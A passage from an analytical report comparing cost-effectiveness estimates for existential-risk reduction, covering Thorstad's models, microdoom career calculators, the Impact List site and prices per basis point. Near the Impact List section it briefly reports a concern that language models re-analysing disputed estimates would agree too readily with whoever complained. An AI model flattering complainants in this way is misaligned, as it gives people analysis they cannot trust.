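The model also gave unstable results when run with a long future. With 150,000 runs, the average value of an existential risk project kept switching between positive and negative, and it settled down only after billions of runs. One reader suggested that this was because projects so rarely change the outcome. If a project has a 1-in-100,000 chance of making the difference between survival and extinction, only one or two runs in 150,000 will matter on average, and there is a 22% chance that none will. The sign of the average can then depend on whether the project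 backfired in the run with the largest future population. The reader proposed calculating the chance of success separately, which would remove much of this noise.

The underlying uncertainty would remain even with a better calculation. Rethink Priorities found that the results depended most on how long humanity survives and how fast it spreads through space. The modellers also drew every input independently, but noted that the expected value of the work could be hugely negative if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would have expanded quickly.

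### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad's central result concerns the first of those inputs, how long humanity survives. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a model by the philosopher Toby Ord in which every century that humanity completes is worth v and every century carries the same extinction risk, r. Call the value of the whole future V. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, and if it does, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again. So

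V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r.

Surviving this century is therefore worth v + V, or v/r. Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risk unchanged. The chance of survival rises by f × r, and the gain is

f × r × v/r = fv.

The risk cancels out. Here is the calculation for a 10% cut:

| Risk per century | Risk this century after the cut | Added chance of survival | Value of surviving | Gain |
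|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2 percentage points | 5v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 50v | 0.1v |
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.02 points | 500v | 0.1v |

When existential risk is higher, a 10% cut removes more risk, but the expected future it protects is shorter. A donor who thinks the risk is very high therefore has no more reason to fund that cut than a donor who thinks it is low, provided both expect the risk to stay constant over time.

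A gain of 0.1v is still large. If a century contains 10 billion lives, it equals a billion lives, which would cost $5 trillion to save with bed nets. But Thorstad denies that the gain is astronomical, because even eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth no more than v. A project that removes one trillionth of the risk is worth a trillionth of a century, or a hundredth of a life, so helping a few people out of poverty may well be better.

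For absolute cuts in risk, such as one basis point, r does not cancel. A cut of one basis point is worth 0.0001 × v/r, which is 5 million lives if the risk is 20% per century and 500 million if it is 0.2%. A higher estimate of the risk in later centuries therefore lowers the value of every basis point.

Some other assumptions raise these values. If the value of each century grows linearly (v, 2v, 3v and so on), a 10% cut is worth 0.5v at 20% risk and 50v at 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5v and about 50,000v. A commenter on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought even quadratic growth might be too cautious, since humanity uses so little of the sun's energy that later centuries could be worth a billion times as much as this one. But cutting the risk by 10% in every future century, which nobody knows how to do, is worth only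 five-ninths of v if the risk is 20% and value stays constant.

### Three mistakes in published estimates

Thorstad uses these results to criticize several well-known calculations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if Earth can support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. That figure is correct only for cumulative risk, the chance that humanity fails at any point in the next billion years. If risk is constant, it can be no higher than about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. Present donors can affect this century's risk, but they can probably do little about the risk a million centuries from now.

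Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity estimate leaves out background risk. It counts 10<sup>16</sup> life-years, which is 10 billion people living for another million years, but humanity could still die out from something else in that time. If each century contains 10<sup>12</sup> life-years and the total extinction risk per century is r, surviving this century is worth 10<sup>12</sup>/r life-years. If r is 20%, that is 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> life-years, and the cost per life-year is 2,000 times as high as they estimated. If r is 1%, the cost is 100 times as high.

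Besides the survey and the model of laboratory accidents, Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated the risk from past deaths in terrorism and war. The laboratory model assumes that one in 10,000 pandemics caused by such research would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". These are the costs per life-year at the highest risk each method gives:

| Method | Published | Total risk 20% per century | Total risk 1% per century |
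|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125 | $250 | $25 |
| Laboratory accidents | $31 | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| Terrorism and war | $18 | $35,000 | $1,800 |

Thorstad's table has $13 where this one has $25. The $13 figure requires a 2% risk from engineered pandemics in a world where the total risk is 1%. Thorstad writes in a note to the paper that he capped the pandemic risk at 1%, and doing so gives $25.

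Thorstad's benchmark for global health is about $100 per life-year. With the survey estimate, the cost per life-year is well below the benchmark if the total risk is 1% and above it if the total risk is 20%. With the other two estimates, it is above the benchmark in both cases. The published figures were all below the benchmark. Background risk therefore changes the conclusion here, but the estimate of biological risk matters about as much.

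Thorstad's third objection is to assuming a very large future population. Birth rates in most rich countries are too low to replace the population, and demographers expect the world's population to start falling by about 2100. If birth rates settle at the levels that the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears consider, at most about 30 billion people have yet to be born, whereas the philosopher William MacAskill had used a figure of 5 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of this argument, which is a large omission for anyone who expects advanced AI, because the number of digital minds would not depend on human birth rates.

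### Greaves and MacAskill's AI example

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that the far-future effects of our actions matter most. Its AI example conservatively assumes that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would reduce existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, which is $10 billion per basis point. The paper compares this with bed nets, which it estimates save 0.025 lives per $100.

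Everything then depends on how many lives are at stake. The first three rows of the table use their estimates of the future population, and the others replace these with Thorstad's assumptions:

| Assumption about the future | Lives at stake | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 trillion |
| Low estimate | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1 million |
| Restricted estimate | 10<sup>14</sup> | 100 |
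| 10 billion lives per century, 1% risk in each | 10<sup>12</sup> | 1 |
| 10 billion lives per century, 20% risk in each | 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 0.05 |
| Birth rates stay low | 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 0.03 |

Their most cautious estimate is that AI safety is 4,000 times as cost-effective as bed nets. It is only twice as cost-effective with a permanent 20% risk per century, and roughly equal with low birth rates. The assumed effect of AI safety spending is the same in every row.

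But the last three rows describe a person who is certain about the long-run future. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper shows that the larger numbers require little optimism. A 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years, with 10 billion lives per century, gives an average of 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. Assigning such a future a one in 4 million chance is enough to make the AI spending as good as bed nets.

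That is a strong reply to the charge that the numbers are inflated, but if a one-in-4-million chance is enough to decide the matter, the comparison rests on a probability that nobody can estimate. The same difficulty arose in a long exchange about the cross-cause model, in which two participants disagreed and neither had any evidence that could settle the question. One valued surviving the present danger at 10<sup>70</sup> happy lives and feared that the model undervalued long-term work by a factor of more than 10<sup>20</sup>. The other answered that, with today's population, so many lives would require a risk of about 10<sup>−60</sup> per century. The first expected risk to fall to basically zero once technology matured, and also expected a far larger population.

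Even assuming that humanity expands rapidly into space, the case for reducing existential risk depends heavily on the speed of expansion. Thorstad reworks a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending $1 million on reducing existential risk beats spending it on global health if the later extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years developing each new system before moving on, humanity spreads 20 times more slowly, and the risk has to be below about 0.15%.

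### If the danger passes

The main reply to Thorstad is that risk will not stay constant. The "time of perils" view, which he traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity faces a short period of danger while it learns to manage powerful technology, and that the risk drops to a very low level if humanity survives it.

Thorstad accepts that this would restore the high value of reducing risk, but only if the danger is brief and the later risk is tiny. Suppose the risk is 20% per century until the danger ends. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth:

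| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

He compares the short period of danger to a weekend on which a person has a 20% chance of dying each day, followed by a long and happy life. It makes sense to spend a lot on surviving such a weekend. But if the same daily risk lasted all year, the person would almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

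Thorstad doubts that the danger will be brief. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds no detailed account of how that would reduce risk as much as the argument needs. He takes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously, in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. But the danger in that model comes from consumption, while the people most worried about existential risk blame new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it.

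Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most for AI safety, which is that advanced AI will either destroy humanity or give it the means to prevent later catastrophes, ending the danger within a century. He mentions it in a footnote, saying a single paper has no room for the questions it raises. His case against the time of perils is therefore weakest for AI safety work, which most of the estimates in this report concern.

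Even a small chance that this story is true can greatly raise the expected value of reducing risk now. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 200v in the first case and 0.1v in the second. The average is about 20v, roughly 200 times the value in a world of constant risk. Thorstad's result is correct for constant risk, but it gives donors little reason to discount risk reduction if they assign even a modest probability to lasting safety.

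*Causes and uncertainty*, Rethink Priorities' overview of the series that includes the cross-cause model, concludes more cautiously that without much confidence in any one scenario for future risk, it is hard to have much confidence in any estimate of the value of reducing it.

### Counting only the next few generations

Donors can avoid most of this dispute by leaving the distant future out of their estimates. On the forum, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* prompted the reply that reducing risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion ($2.34 billion per basis point) would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities, even if future generations are given no weight.

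A companion calculation to the cross-cause model goes slightly further and counts everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years. It tests twelve hypothetical existential risk projects against malaria nets and campaigns to free hens from cages. Its results imply the following break-even prices, with risk-neutral averages throughout:

| Alternative | Healthy years gained per $1,000 | Price at which existential risk work does equally well |
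|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 19 | About $6 billion per basis point |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weight on hens | 73 | About $1.6 billion |
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' weight on hens | 1,132 | About $100 million |

To be ten times as cost-effective as the nets, a project would have to cost no more than about $670 million per basis point. Buhl's team had used a slightly stricter limit of $500 million. ALLFED's midpoint for AI safety was $220 million. At that price, AI safety is nearly 30 times as cost-effective as the nets. If hens count as much as Rethink Priorities thinks, it is about half as cost-effective as the cage-free campaigns.

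The case for AI safety over global health can therefore hold even without counting lives beyond the next few generations, if the estimated effect on risk is roughly right. The case for AI safety over animal welfare depends on how much a hen's suffering counts. Risk-averse donors have a further reason for doubt, because the projects that stayed competitive under mild risk aversion were those assumed to be very likely to lower existential risk.

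In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) began to allocate money based on such comparisons. Its Cross-Cause Fund pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities compares these funds by what their next dollar would achieve, using a newer model that covers moral weights, time discounting and attitudes to risk. Its staff could not agree on default inputs in 2023, but those were only starting points that users could change. For the pooled fund, Rethink Priorities has to choose the inputs itself, and its choices affect where donors' money goes.

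## Lives-saved calculators for careers and donations

Donors to the Cross-Cause Fund let Rethink Priorities choose the inputs. People who want to decide for themselves where to work or give can use simpler calculators, most of which one person built and posted on a forum. An early one, on the Global Priorities Project's website, estimates the chance that joining the AI safety research community will avert an existential catastrophe. The user enters the total risk from AI, the share of that risk that doubling the community would remove, and the community's eventual size. With a 10% risk, a 3% share and 500 people, the chance is roughly six in a million.

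*How much does work in AI safety help the world?*, the post that introduced the tool, proposes a test for the result. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, so someone whose career has much less than a one-in-10-billion chance of averting catastrophe could probably use their share of influence better elsewhere. Hardly any estimate could fail this test. With the same risk and the same 500 people, an estimate would fail only if doubling the community removed less than one two-millionth of the risk. One reader complained that they were now confused about two questions instead of one, but the tool's makers thought the separate questions were at least easier to approach than the whole.

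### The value to people now alive

Gregory Lewis wrote *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* in 2018 to test the common belief that reducing existential risk matters only to people who put great value on creating future generations. He counted only the 247 billion years of life that people then alive had left. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and reduces that risk by a relative 1%. Over the century, the project would cost $100 billion and lower the risk from 1% to 0.99%, a reduction of one basis point.

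If $1 billion removes one chance in a million of extinction in a single year, it saves 247,000 life-years on average, at about $4,000 each. Lewis replaced the single numbers with ranges and got $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year, with a mean of $9,200. Simulations in which the project achieves little probably inflate that mean, as they do NunoSempere's $94 billion benchmark. Dividing the $1 billion by the model's average benefit, about 330,000 life-years, gives a more useful figure of $3,000 per life-year.

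At either price, the project is less cost-effective than the best global health charities but compares well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare. Lewis drew the same modest conclusion. His result depends mostly on the assumed 1% cut, which he took from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on engineered pandemics. One commenter read the $1 billion as a single payment for the whole century and got a cost 100 times lower. Lewis agreed that a single payment with that effect would be 100 times as good.

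Two estimates for AI assume prices much closer to the commenter's. All three assume a cut of 1% of the risk's value:

| | Lewis | Commenter's AI version | *Prioritizing x-risks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of the cut | $100 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Basis points removed | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost per present life | $130,000 | $125 | $375 |

The commenter was describing someone with a strong personal conviction that AI is dangerous, and was "probably not quite as optimistic" as that. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* based its cost estimate on an 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%, and on a guess that the spending would last 30 years. The post left open whether 80,000 Hours meant 1% of the risk or one percentage point. The second reading would lower the cost per life from $375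 to $37.50.

Another commenter had helped build a similar model at the Centre for Effective Altruism. It estimated a cost of about £2 per year of healthy life, which the commenter now thought was at least 10 to 100 times too low. The commenter considered Lewis's estimate of the cost of reducing risk better justified, because the Centre's was "just pulled from the air as 'reasonable sounding'".

### Microdooms per career

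A 2023 model estimates how many "microdooms", or one-in-a-million chances of existential catastrophe, one more AI safety career would avert. It assumes that 350 people work in the field, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that a field of that size would remove 20 percentage points of risk. Assuming diminishing returns, it estimates that the next career would avert 49 microdooms, or save about 390,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many people at $5,000 each would cost nearly $2 billion.

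A simple logarithmic curve reproduces this result. If n people remove

0.2 × ln(n) / ln(100,000)

of the risk, the next person removes about 0.2 / (n × ln(100,000)), which is 49.6 microdooms when n is 350. The curve also shows how much the field must already have achieved:

| People in the field | Risk removed so far | Effect of the next person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 points | 1,700 microdooms |
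| 350 | 10.2 points | 50 |
| 2,000 | 13.2 points | 8.7 |
| 10,000 | 16 points | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 20 points | 0.17 |

On this curve, the first 350 people had already removed about 10 points of risk, half of what the ideal field could achieve. That is hard to believe, and it is about twice the most that NunoSempere thought the community could have achieved. The first ten people alone would have removed 4 points, as much as the last 90,000 would remove.

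Correcting this history lowers the estimate by about a third. A flatter curve, 0.2 × ln(1 + n/1,000) / ln(101), still reaches 20 points at 100,000 people but gives only 1.3 points for the first 350, so the next person averts 32 microdooms instead of 49. The assumed 20 points matters more because the result is proportional to it. If 100,000 people could remove only 2 points, the original estimate would fall from 49 microdooms to 5. There is no evidence about what a field of 100,000 would do.

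The same post gives two other estimates. The first assumes that growth from 350 to 10,000 people would remove 10 percentage points of risk, with each recruit contributing equally, so each averts 10 microdooms. The second assumes that the present 350 people have already removed 10 points and that a tenth of them did 90% of the good. The median person then averts 31 microdooms, while the mean is 286, higher than the figure for someone at the 90th percentile. The mean is 10 points divided by 350 people, so applying it to a newcomer assumes they will achieve as much as the average person already in the field. The logarithmic curve gives the next person about a sixth of the mean.

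The post concluded that every additional professional averts at least one microdoom. That holds on its own curve only until the field reaches about 17,000 people. The field has also grown since 2023. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts it at around 2,000 people, which lowers the curve's estimate from 49 microdooms to about 9. Claire Zabel, commenting on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* in September 2025, pointed out that cost-effectiveness estimates go out of date faster in AI safety than in global health. A line of research can go out of fashion within a few years, and an election can sharply lower the value of a group that works with one political party.

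Some readers liked microdooms because people who disagree about how many future lives are at stake can still use the same unit. One reader replied that two people may disagree a hundredfold about how many microdooms a project averts if one expects the dangerous period to last 100 times as long.

### A deliberately sceptical calculator

Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between AI safety research and starting a company in order to donate the profits. Hazem built a calculator in 2026 with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and chose inputs meant to set a minimum value for a research career:

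| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Risk removed by each doubling of research | 5% of its value |
| The whole field's research | 15,000 researcher-years |
| The student's research | 1.7 researcher-years |
| Share that nobody else would have done | 30% |
| People at stake | about 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 |

The student's contribution is small because the career in the calculator ends when AI reaches human level, around 2033. That leaves 3.6 years after graduation. Norwegian data on academic output also suggest that junior researchers produce 30% to 70% as much as the average. The 90 billion people include future generations of 3.3 billion births each, with a 2% chance per generation that something other than AI ends humanity. Hazem then halved the total because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent.

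The calculator values the career at $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities. It also assumes that advanced AI may soon end poverty or kill the people a donor has saved, which lowers a donation's value to 74% of what it would otherwise be. Matching the career would therefore take about $18.4 million in donations, or $5.1 million for each year worked. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the figure is about $450,000 a year.

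Multiplying the stated inputs gives about $7 million, not the published $13.6 million. Leaving out the halving for permanence would bring the product to about $13 million, which may explain the gap. Hazem also wrote that a more sceptical user, who lowers the chance of catastrophe to 0.38% and the effect of each doubling to 3%, gets $1 million a year, but scaling the $5.1 million in proportion gives about $1.5 million.

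The member of Samotsvety also found that the "January 2026" forecast Hazem had cited for the arrival of human-level AI did not exist. Hazem thought the error in the probability of catastrophe probably arose while Claude was finding sources, said other numbers were likely to be wrong too, and advised users to enter their own. The Samotsvety member, however, considered the other default inputs reasonable. Changing only the probability to Samotsvety's real 25% raises the result from $5.1 million a year to $170 million.

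A career averts about 2,700 times as many microdooms in the 2023 model as it does on Hazem's stated inputs:

| | 2023 model | Hazem's inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by doubling the work | 1.2 points | 0.0375 points | 32 |
| Recruit's share of the work | 1 in 350 | 1 in 8,800 | 25 |
| Share nobody else would have done | 100% | 30% | 3.3 |
| Microdooms averted | 50 | 0.018 | 2,700 |

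The first row is the least certain, as Hazem acknowledged when he said, "I'll have to make it up." The 5% comes from a commenter on a 2022 forum post, who suggested using 5% to 10% per doubling to estimate marginal instead of average impact. The method is an improvement, but the percentage is still the commenter's guess.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a best guess that someone would have to donate £62.5 million a year to match a researcher's impact. It multiplies all the life-years at stake by a 50% chance of a 5% cut in risk, but the 5% is ambiguous. The calculation is correct only if it means 5 percentage points. If it means a twentieth of a 10% risk, the figure falls to £6.25 million.

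Commenters on Hazem's article also questioned the comparison with GiveWell, since someone who accepts the calculator's case for AI safety could donate to AI safety instead. One commenter thought that matching the career this way would take far less than $1 million a year. Hazem replied that the article was for people who believed in global health and doubted AI risk. That is a reasonable audience, but for a student choosing between research and earning money to donate, the $5.1 million greatly exaggerates how much they would have to give. If their donation could pay for an equally good researcher, they would only have to cover that person's salary and costs.

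### Whether the work helps or harms

None of these calculators allows for the possibility that a career raises the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on Hazem's article, "All of the difficulty here is having the sign of your impact be positive." He argued that even worthless research does harm by taking attention from better work, and that researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, believed that much past safety research had been harmful because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development.

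Hazem suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of research lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises it by 10%. The average is an 8% reduction, so allowing for harm would lower the estimate by only a fifth. Much less favourable odds are also plausible. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* reports that Holden Karnofsky puts the chance that his own actions are making things worse at 49%. If the good and bad outcomes are equally large, a career with those odds keeps 2% of its estimated value. The $5.1 million a year would fall to about $100,000, and the 49 microdooms would fall to about one.

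Good and bad outcomes are unlikely to be exactly equal, so the true adjustment could be much smaller, or could make the total negative. Dickens did not think adding another input would solve this. He advised people not to start a career in AI safety until they could explain why earlier work had done harm and how they would avoid repeating it. This advice is better than any of the multipliers because it makes people consider the particular job they might take, while the calculators give everyone in the field about the same value.

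### Impact List

Impact List, a website released in 2026, applies the same kind of calculation to donations. It ranks 73 donors, most of them very wealthy, by the expected number of lives their giving saves. Its maker hopes that billionaires will give more, or give more effectively, to improve their rank. Of the site's 28 causes, AI existential risk is the most cost-effective under the default assumptions, at about $137 per life. The maker puts the chance of widespread adoption below 1% but considers the project worth a try.

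The site converts money into years of healthy life in two ways. A "standard effect" assumes a fixed cost per healthy year. A "population effect", which the site uses for existential risks, assumes that money changes the probability of an event. Its inputs are the cost of changing that probability by one in a million, the share of the population affected, the yearly change in each person's welfare, and the effect's delay and duration. The site adds up the healthy years and counts every 80 as one life.

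For AI, a microprobability costs $1.2 million. At $137 per life, that saves about 8,800 lives, or 700,000 healthy years. A microprobability corresponds to 8,300 of the 8.3 billion people now alive, so the site's figures imply about 84 years for each. People now alive have only about 40 years left on average, so roughly half of the benefit must go to people born later in the century the site covers by default. Counting only people now alive would raise the cost to about $290 per life.

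Users can change the costs, the time horizon, population growth and the discount rate, and share the resulting ranking. In one preset for people who value the distant future, the population grows a millionfold over roughly 700 million years.

AI language models did most of the research for Impact List. They gathered records of donations and combined existing cost-effectiveness studies into estimates, some of which the maker reviewed. Each estimate lists its assumptions, but users usually can't see the prompts behind it. When Denkenberger disputed ALLFED's entry, the maker had two language models write a new analysis and published the transcripts. The maker considered handling all feedback this way but feared that the models would agree too readily with whoever complained. Because the models rely heavily on earlier estimates from the same community, a match between Impact List and one of those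 estimates only weakly confirms either.

The site's maker lists other limits. The site does not separate marginal from average effects, account for whether another donor would have given the money, or adjust for inflation. It counts money as donated once it reaches a foundation the donor controls. It also gives a donation the same value whatever its date, although the software could allow for dates. Ignoring dates is a serious simplification for AI safety, since the 2023 model's estimate for one more researcher falls by more than 80% as the field grows from 350 people to 2,000.

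Readers objected most to the phrase "lives saved". One thought most people would take it to mean lives that donors had already saved, and suggested showing certain and expected lives separately. One commenter on *Introducing Impact List* appears near the bottom of the ranking, with 404 lives saved. At $137 per life, a donor could reach that figure by giving about $55,000 to AI safety. That donation would have roughly a 1 in 20 million chance of preventing extinction, and would almost certainly save nobody. The site also counts some additional births as lives saved. Its maker considered relabeling them "life equivalents", which would be more accurate but less likely to attract the public.

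Others objected that the site ignores deaths that donors cause. The site subtracts the harm done by donations, including money given to make AI more powerful, and excludes the proceeds of crime. It leaves out everything else donors do because, the maker said, including it would have been too much work for a first version. After readers complained about billionaires who had given away a tiny part of their fortunes, the maker let users sort by the share of wealth donated. But a founder who grew rich by speeding up dangerous AI and gave some of the money to safety research would still rank highly for lives saved, even if the company had raised the risk more than the donations lowered it.

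## The estimates compared in one unit

Impact List's estimate for AI safety, $1.2 million per microprobability, equals $120 million per basis point, because a basis point is 100 microprobabilities. Salamon's 12.5 cents per life converts to $87,500 per basis point, and Cotra's $200 trillion per world saved converts to $20 billion. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis models $1 billion as reducing the risk by 1.3 in a million, which is about $77 billion per basis point.

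The two career estimates give the risk a person removes but not what the person costs. The table uses $150,000 a year, chosen so that a forty-year career costs the $6 million that ALLFED assumed. At that rate, the 2023 model's estimate of 49 microdooms per career works out to $12 million per basis point. Hazem's estimate of 0.018 microdooms for 3.6 years of work works out to $3 billion per basis point.

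Two rows show different quantities from the rest. Zhang (2021) proposed funding bars in *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%*, and Open Philanthropy's figure is a deliberately pessimistic floor for what its last dollar could achieve. A dash means either that there is no figure or that converting the estimate to lives would be wrong because it covers more than extinction.

| Estimate | Who made it | What it prices | Per basis point | Per present life | Stated interval, per basis point | Later change |
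|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salamon, 2009 | Institute researcher | AI safety work (average) | $87,500 | $0.13 | – | Lowered in 2013, no new figure |
| ALLFED, 2022 | The organization itself | Resilient food (average) | $1.6 million | – | $50,000 to $50 million | Cost conceded to be too low, no new figure |
| Career model, 2023 | Individual | Next AI safety career (marginal) | $12 million | $15 | – | Left standing |
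| NunoSempere, 2026 | Outside analyst | AI safety field so far (average) | $27 million | $33 | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | Replaces his 2021 answer of over $70 billion |
| Impact List, 2026 | Outside analyst | AI safety donations (average and marginal not separated) | $120 million | $150 | – | Left standing |
| ALLFED on AI safety, 2022 | Advocate of a rival cause | AI safety after $3 billion of spending (marginal) | $220 million | $275 | $10 million to $5 billion | Was $500 million in 2021 |
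| Buhl, 2022 | Outside analyst | Resilient-food pilots (average) | $260 million | – | $2.2 million to $2.7 billion | Impact List tripled it |
| Zhang, 2021 | Individual | Willingness to pay (bar) | $100 million to $1 billion | $125 to $1,250 | – | Leaning higher in 2022 |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Outside analyst | Illustrative AI megaproject (average) | $530 million to $27 billion | $660 to $34,000 | – | Never endorsed |
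| Hazem, 2026 | Individual | AI safety career, sceptical inputs (marginal) | $3 billion | $3,750 | – | Risk input corrected, result not recalculated |
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Funder, about its own money | Faster pandemic response (floor) | $20 billion | $25,000 | – | Left standing |
| Lewis, 2018 | Individual | Generic risk reduction (average) | $77 billion | $100,000 | $37 billion to $640 billion | Left standing |

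The Center for AI Safety's research years and AI Safety Camp's cost per new researcher are missing because converting them requires a guess about how much risk a researcher removes. At $30,000 per recruit, the camp would spend about $61,000 per basis point of risk reduction if each recruit averted 49 microdooms, which is less than Salamon's figure, and $167 million if each averted 0.018. The $61,000 figure is so low mainly because it leaves out forty years of salary for each recruit.

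### Prices for different things

The estimates in the table range from $87,500 to $77 billion, a factor of nearly 900,000. Six are for the cost of actual AI safety work, and these differ by a factor of 34,000. Without the 2009 figure, the remaining five differ by a factor of 250. Hazem's estimate mistakenly uses a 0.75% risk where Samotsvety's figure was 25%. Correcting this lowers the estimate to $90 million, and the five then range from $12 million to $220 million, a factor of 18.

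The estimates agree closely for guesses of this kind, but that is weak evidence that they are right, because the people making them read one another's work and share many assumptions. Two of the other prices were even calculated from ALLFED's cost of a career, using the conversion above.

Putting bars and floors in one list can change a funding decision. In *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*, Grilo (2022) took the median of six bars, which works out to $460 million per basis point. One of the six was Open Philanthropy's $20 billion. Denkenberger objected that the other five people had given the bar for money spent now, whereas Open Philanthropy had estimated the value of its last dollar. Grilo thought the figure differed from the others mostly because Open Philanthropy had meant it to be conservative. Under either explanation, the $20 billion figure does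 not belong in the median, which falls to $300 million without it.

The climate fund's average estimate was $1.6 billion per basis point, which fails the median bar but easily passes the floor. Its median estimate was $160 billion, about 100 times worse, and fails both.

The two estimates also assume different amounts of past spending. NunoSempere's covers a field that had cost about $800 million, at the midpoints of his ranges, while ALLFED's is for the next dollar after $3 billion. If returns are logarithmic, ALLFED's $220 million would have been about $60 million at the $800 million mark. On that assumption, the difference in past spending accounts for nearly a factor of four in the eightfold gap, and disagreement about the work accounts for only about a factor of two.

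### Which inputs matter most

Three of the AI estimates separate the size of the risk from the share that work can remove:

| Input | Salamon | ALLFED | Hazem | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from AI | 64% | 5% | 0.75% | 85 |
| Share of it the work removes | 12% | 3% | 5% | 4 |
| Cost of that work | $61 million | $3 billion | $2.25 billion | 49 |
| Resulting price per basis point | $80,000 | $200 million | $600 million | 7,500 |

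These prices differ from those in the main table because they leave out smaller adjustments, such as Hazem's 30% chance that nobody else would have done the work. The 2,500-fold gap between Salamon and ALLFED is the product of a 13-fold difference in risk, a fourfold difference in the share of that risk removed and a 49-fold difference in cost. Cost, which depends on the size of the field, therefore explains more of the gap than any single belief about AI does.

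The share of the risk that work can remove matters more than the similar estimates of it suggest. ALLFED's 3% is the centre of a range from 0.1% to 10%, and Hazem and Lewis both borrowed their figures. People who can't measure the share tend to choose a small round number, so their answers agree much more closely than their knowledge justifies.

When an analyst gives honest ranges, most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the effect of the work. NunoSempere's range for the risk removed by the AI safety community was 200-fold, and his range for the community's size was 33-fold. His ranges for annual cost per person and length of career were each only a little over twofold. If these inputs are independent, the risk removed accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the result on a logarithmic scale, and the size of the community accounts for most of the rest.

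The number of people counted doesn't affect a price per basis point, but it can outweigh every other factor in a price per life. Estimates that count only people now alive use between 7 billion and 8.3 billion. Using Hazem's 90 billion instead lowers the price per life about elevenfold, and using Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> lowers it by a factor of over 100 trillion. A donor comparing AI safety with bed nets has to decide how many people to count, but the choice hardly matters when comparing two AI safety groups, because the same number multiplies both.

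### Which estimates changed, and why

Criticism prompted most of the changes. Salamon lowered her estimate after Kruel publicized it and Muehlhauser disowned the claim that it was robust. After Bates called the figure absurd, ALLFED conceded that its programme would cost more. Hazem added a correction after a member of Samotsvety found that a probability was wrong. None of them published a new result.

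Zhang revised the estimate without any obvious outside pressure. In September 2022, Zhang saw more reasons to think the original range understated the cost of reducing existential risk than to think it overstated it. But Zhang argued that overspending on marginal projects does more damage than underspending, which is a reason to keep the funding bar strict even if good projects are expensive.

NunoSempere came closest to withdrawing a figure when he decided that his 2021 estimate of over $70 billion answered the wrong question. One estimate became more favourable to AI safety, which competes with ALLFED's own cause. The ranges that Grilo took from ALLFED's two papers imply that the cost of AI safety fell from about $500 million per basis point in 2021 to $220 million in 2022.

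New spending should have changed several of the estimates but mostly hasn't. With the roughly 2,000 people now in the field, the 2023 career model's curve gives about $69 million per basis point instead of $12 million. Denkenberger discussed the growth in AI safety spending in 2026 but did not rerun his model. None of the changes to the estimates was based on a measured outcome, such as the number of trained researchers who stayed in the field.

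Four of these revisions have a clear direction. Three made the work look less cost-effective, and one made it look more cost-effective. If the direction of each were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen 62% of the time, so the sample is too small to show a trend. Global health has a longer history of such estimates. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer said that $200 could save a life, and GiveWell expected one charity to save lives for under $1,000 each. GiveWell now estimates that bed nets save a life for about $5,000. Inflation explains a little of that increase, but early optimism probably explains more.

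### The optimizer's curse

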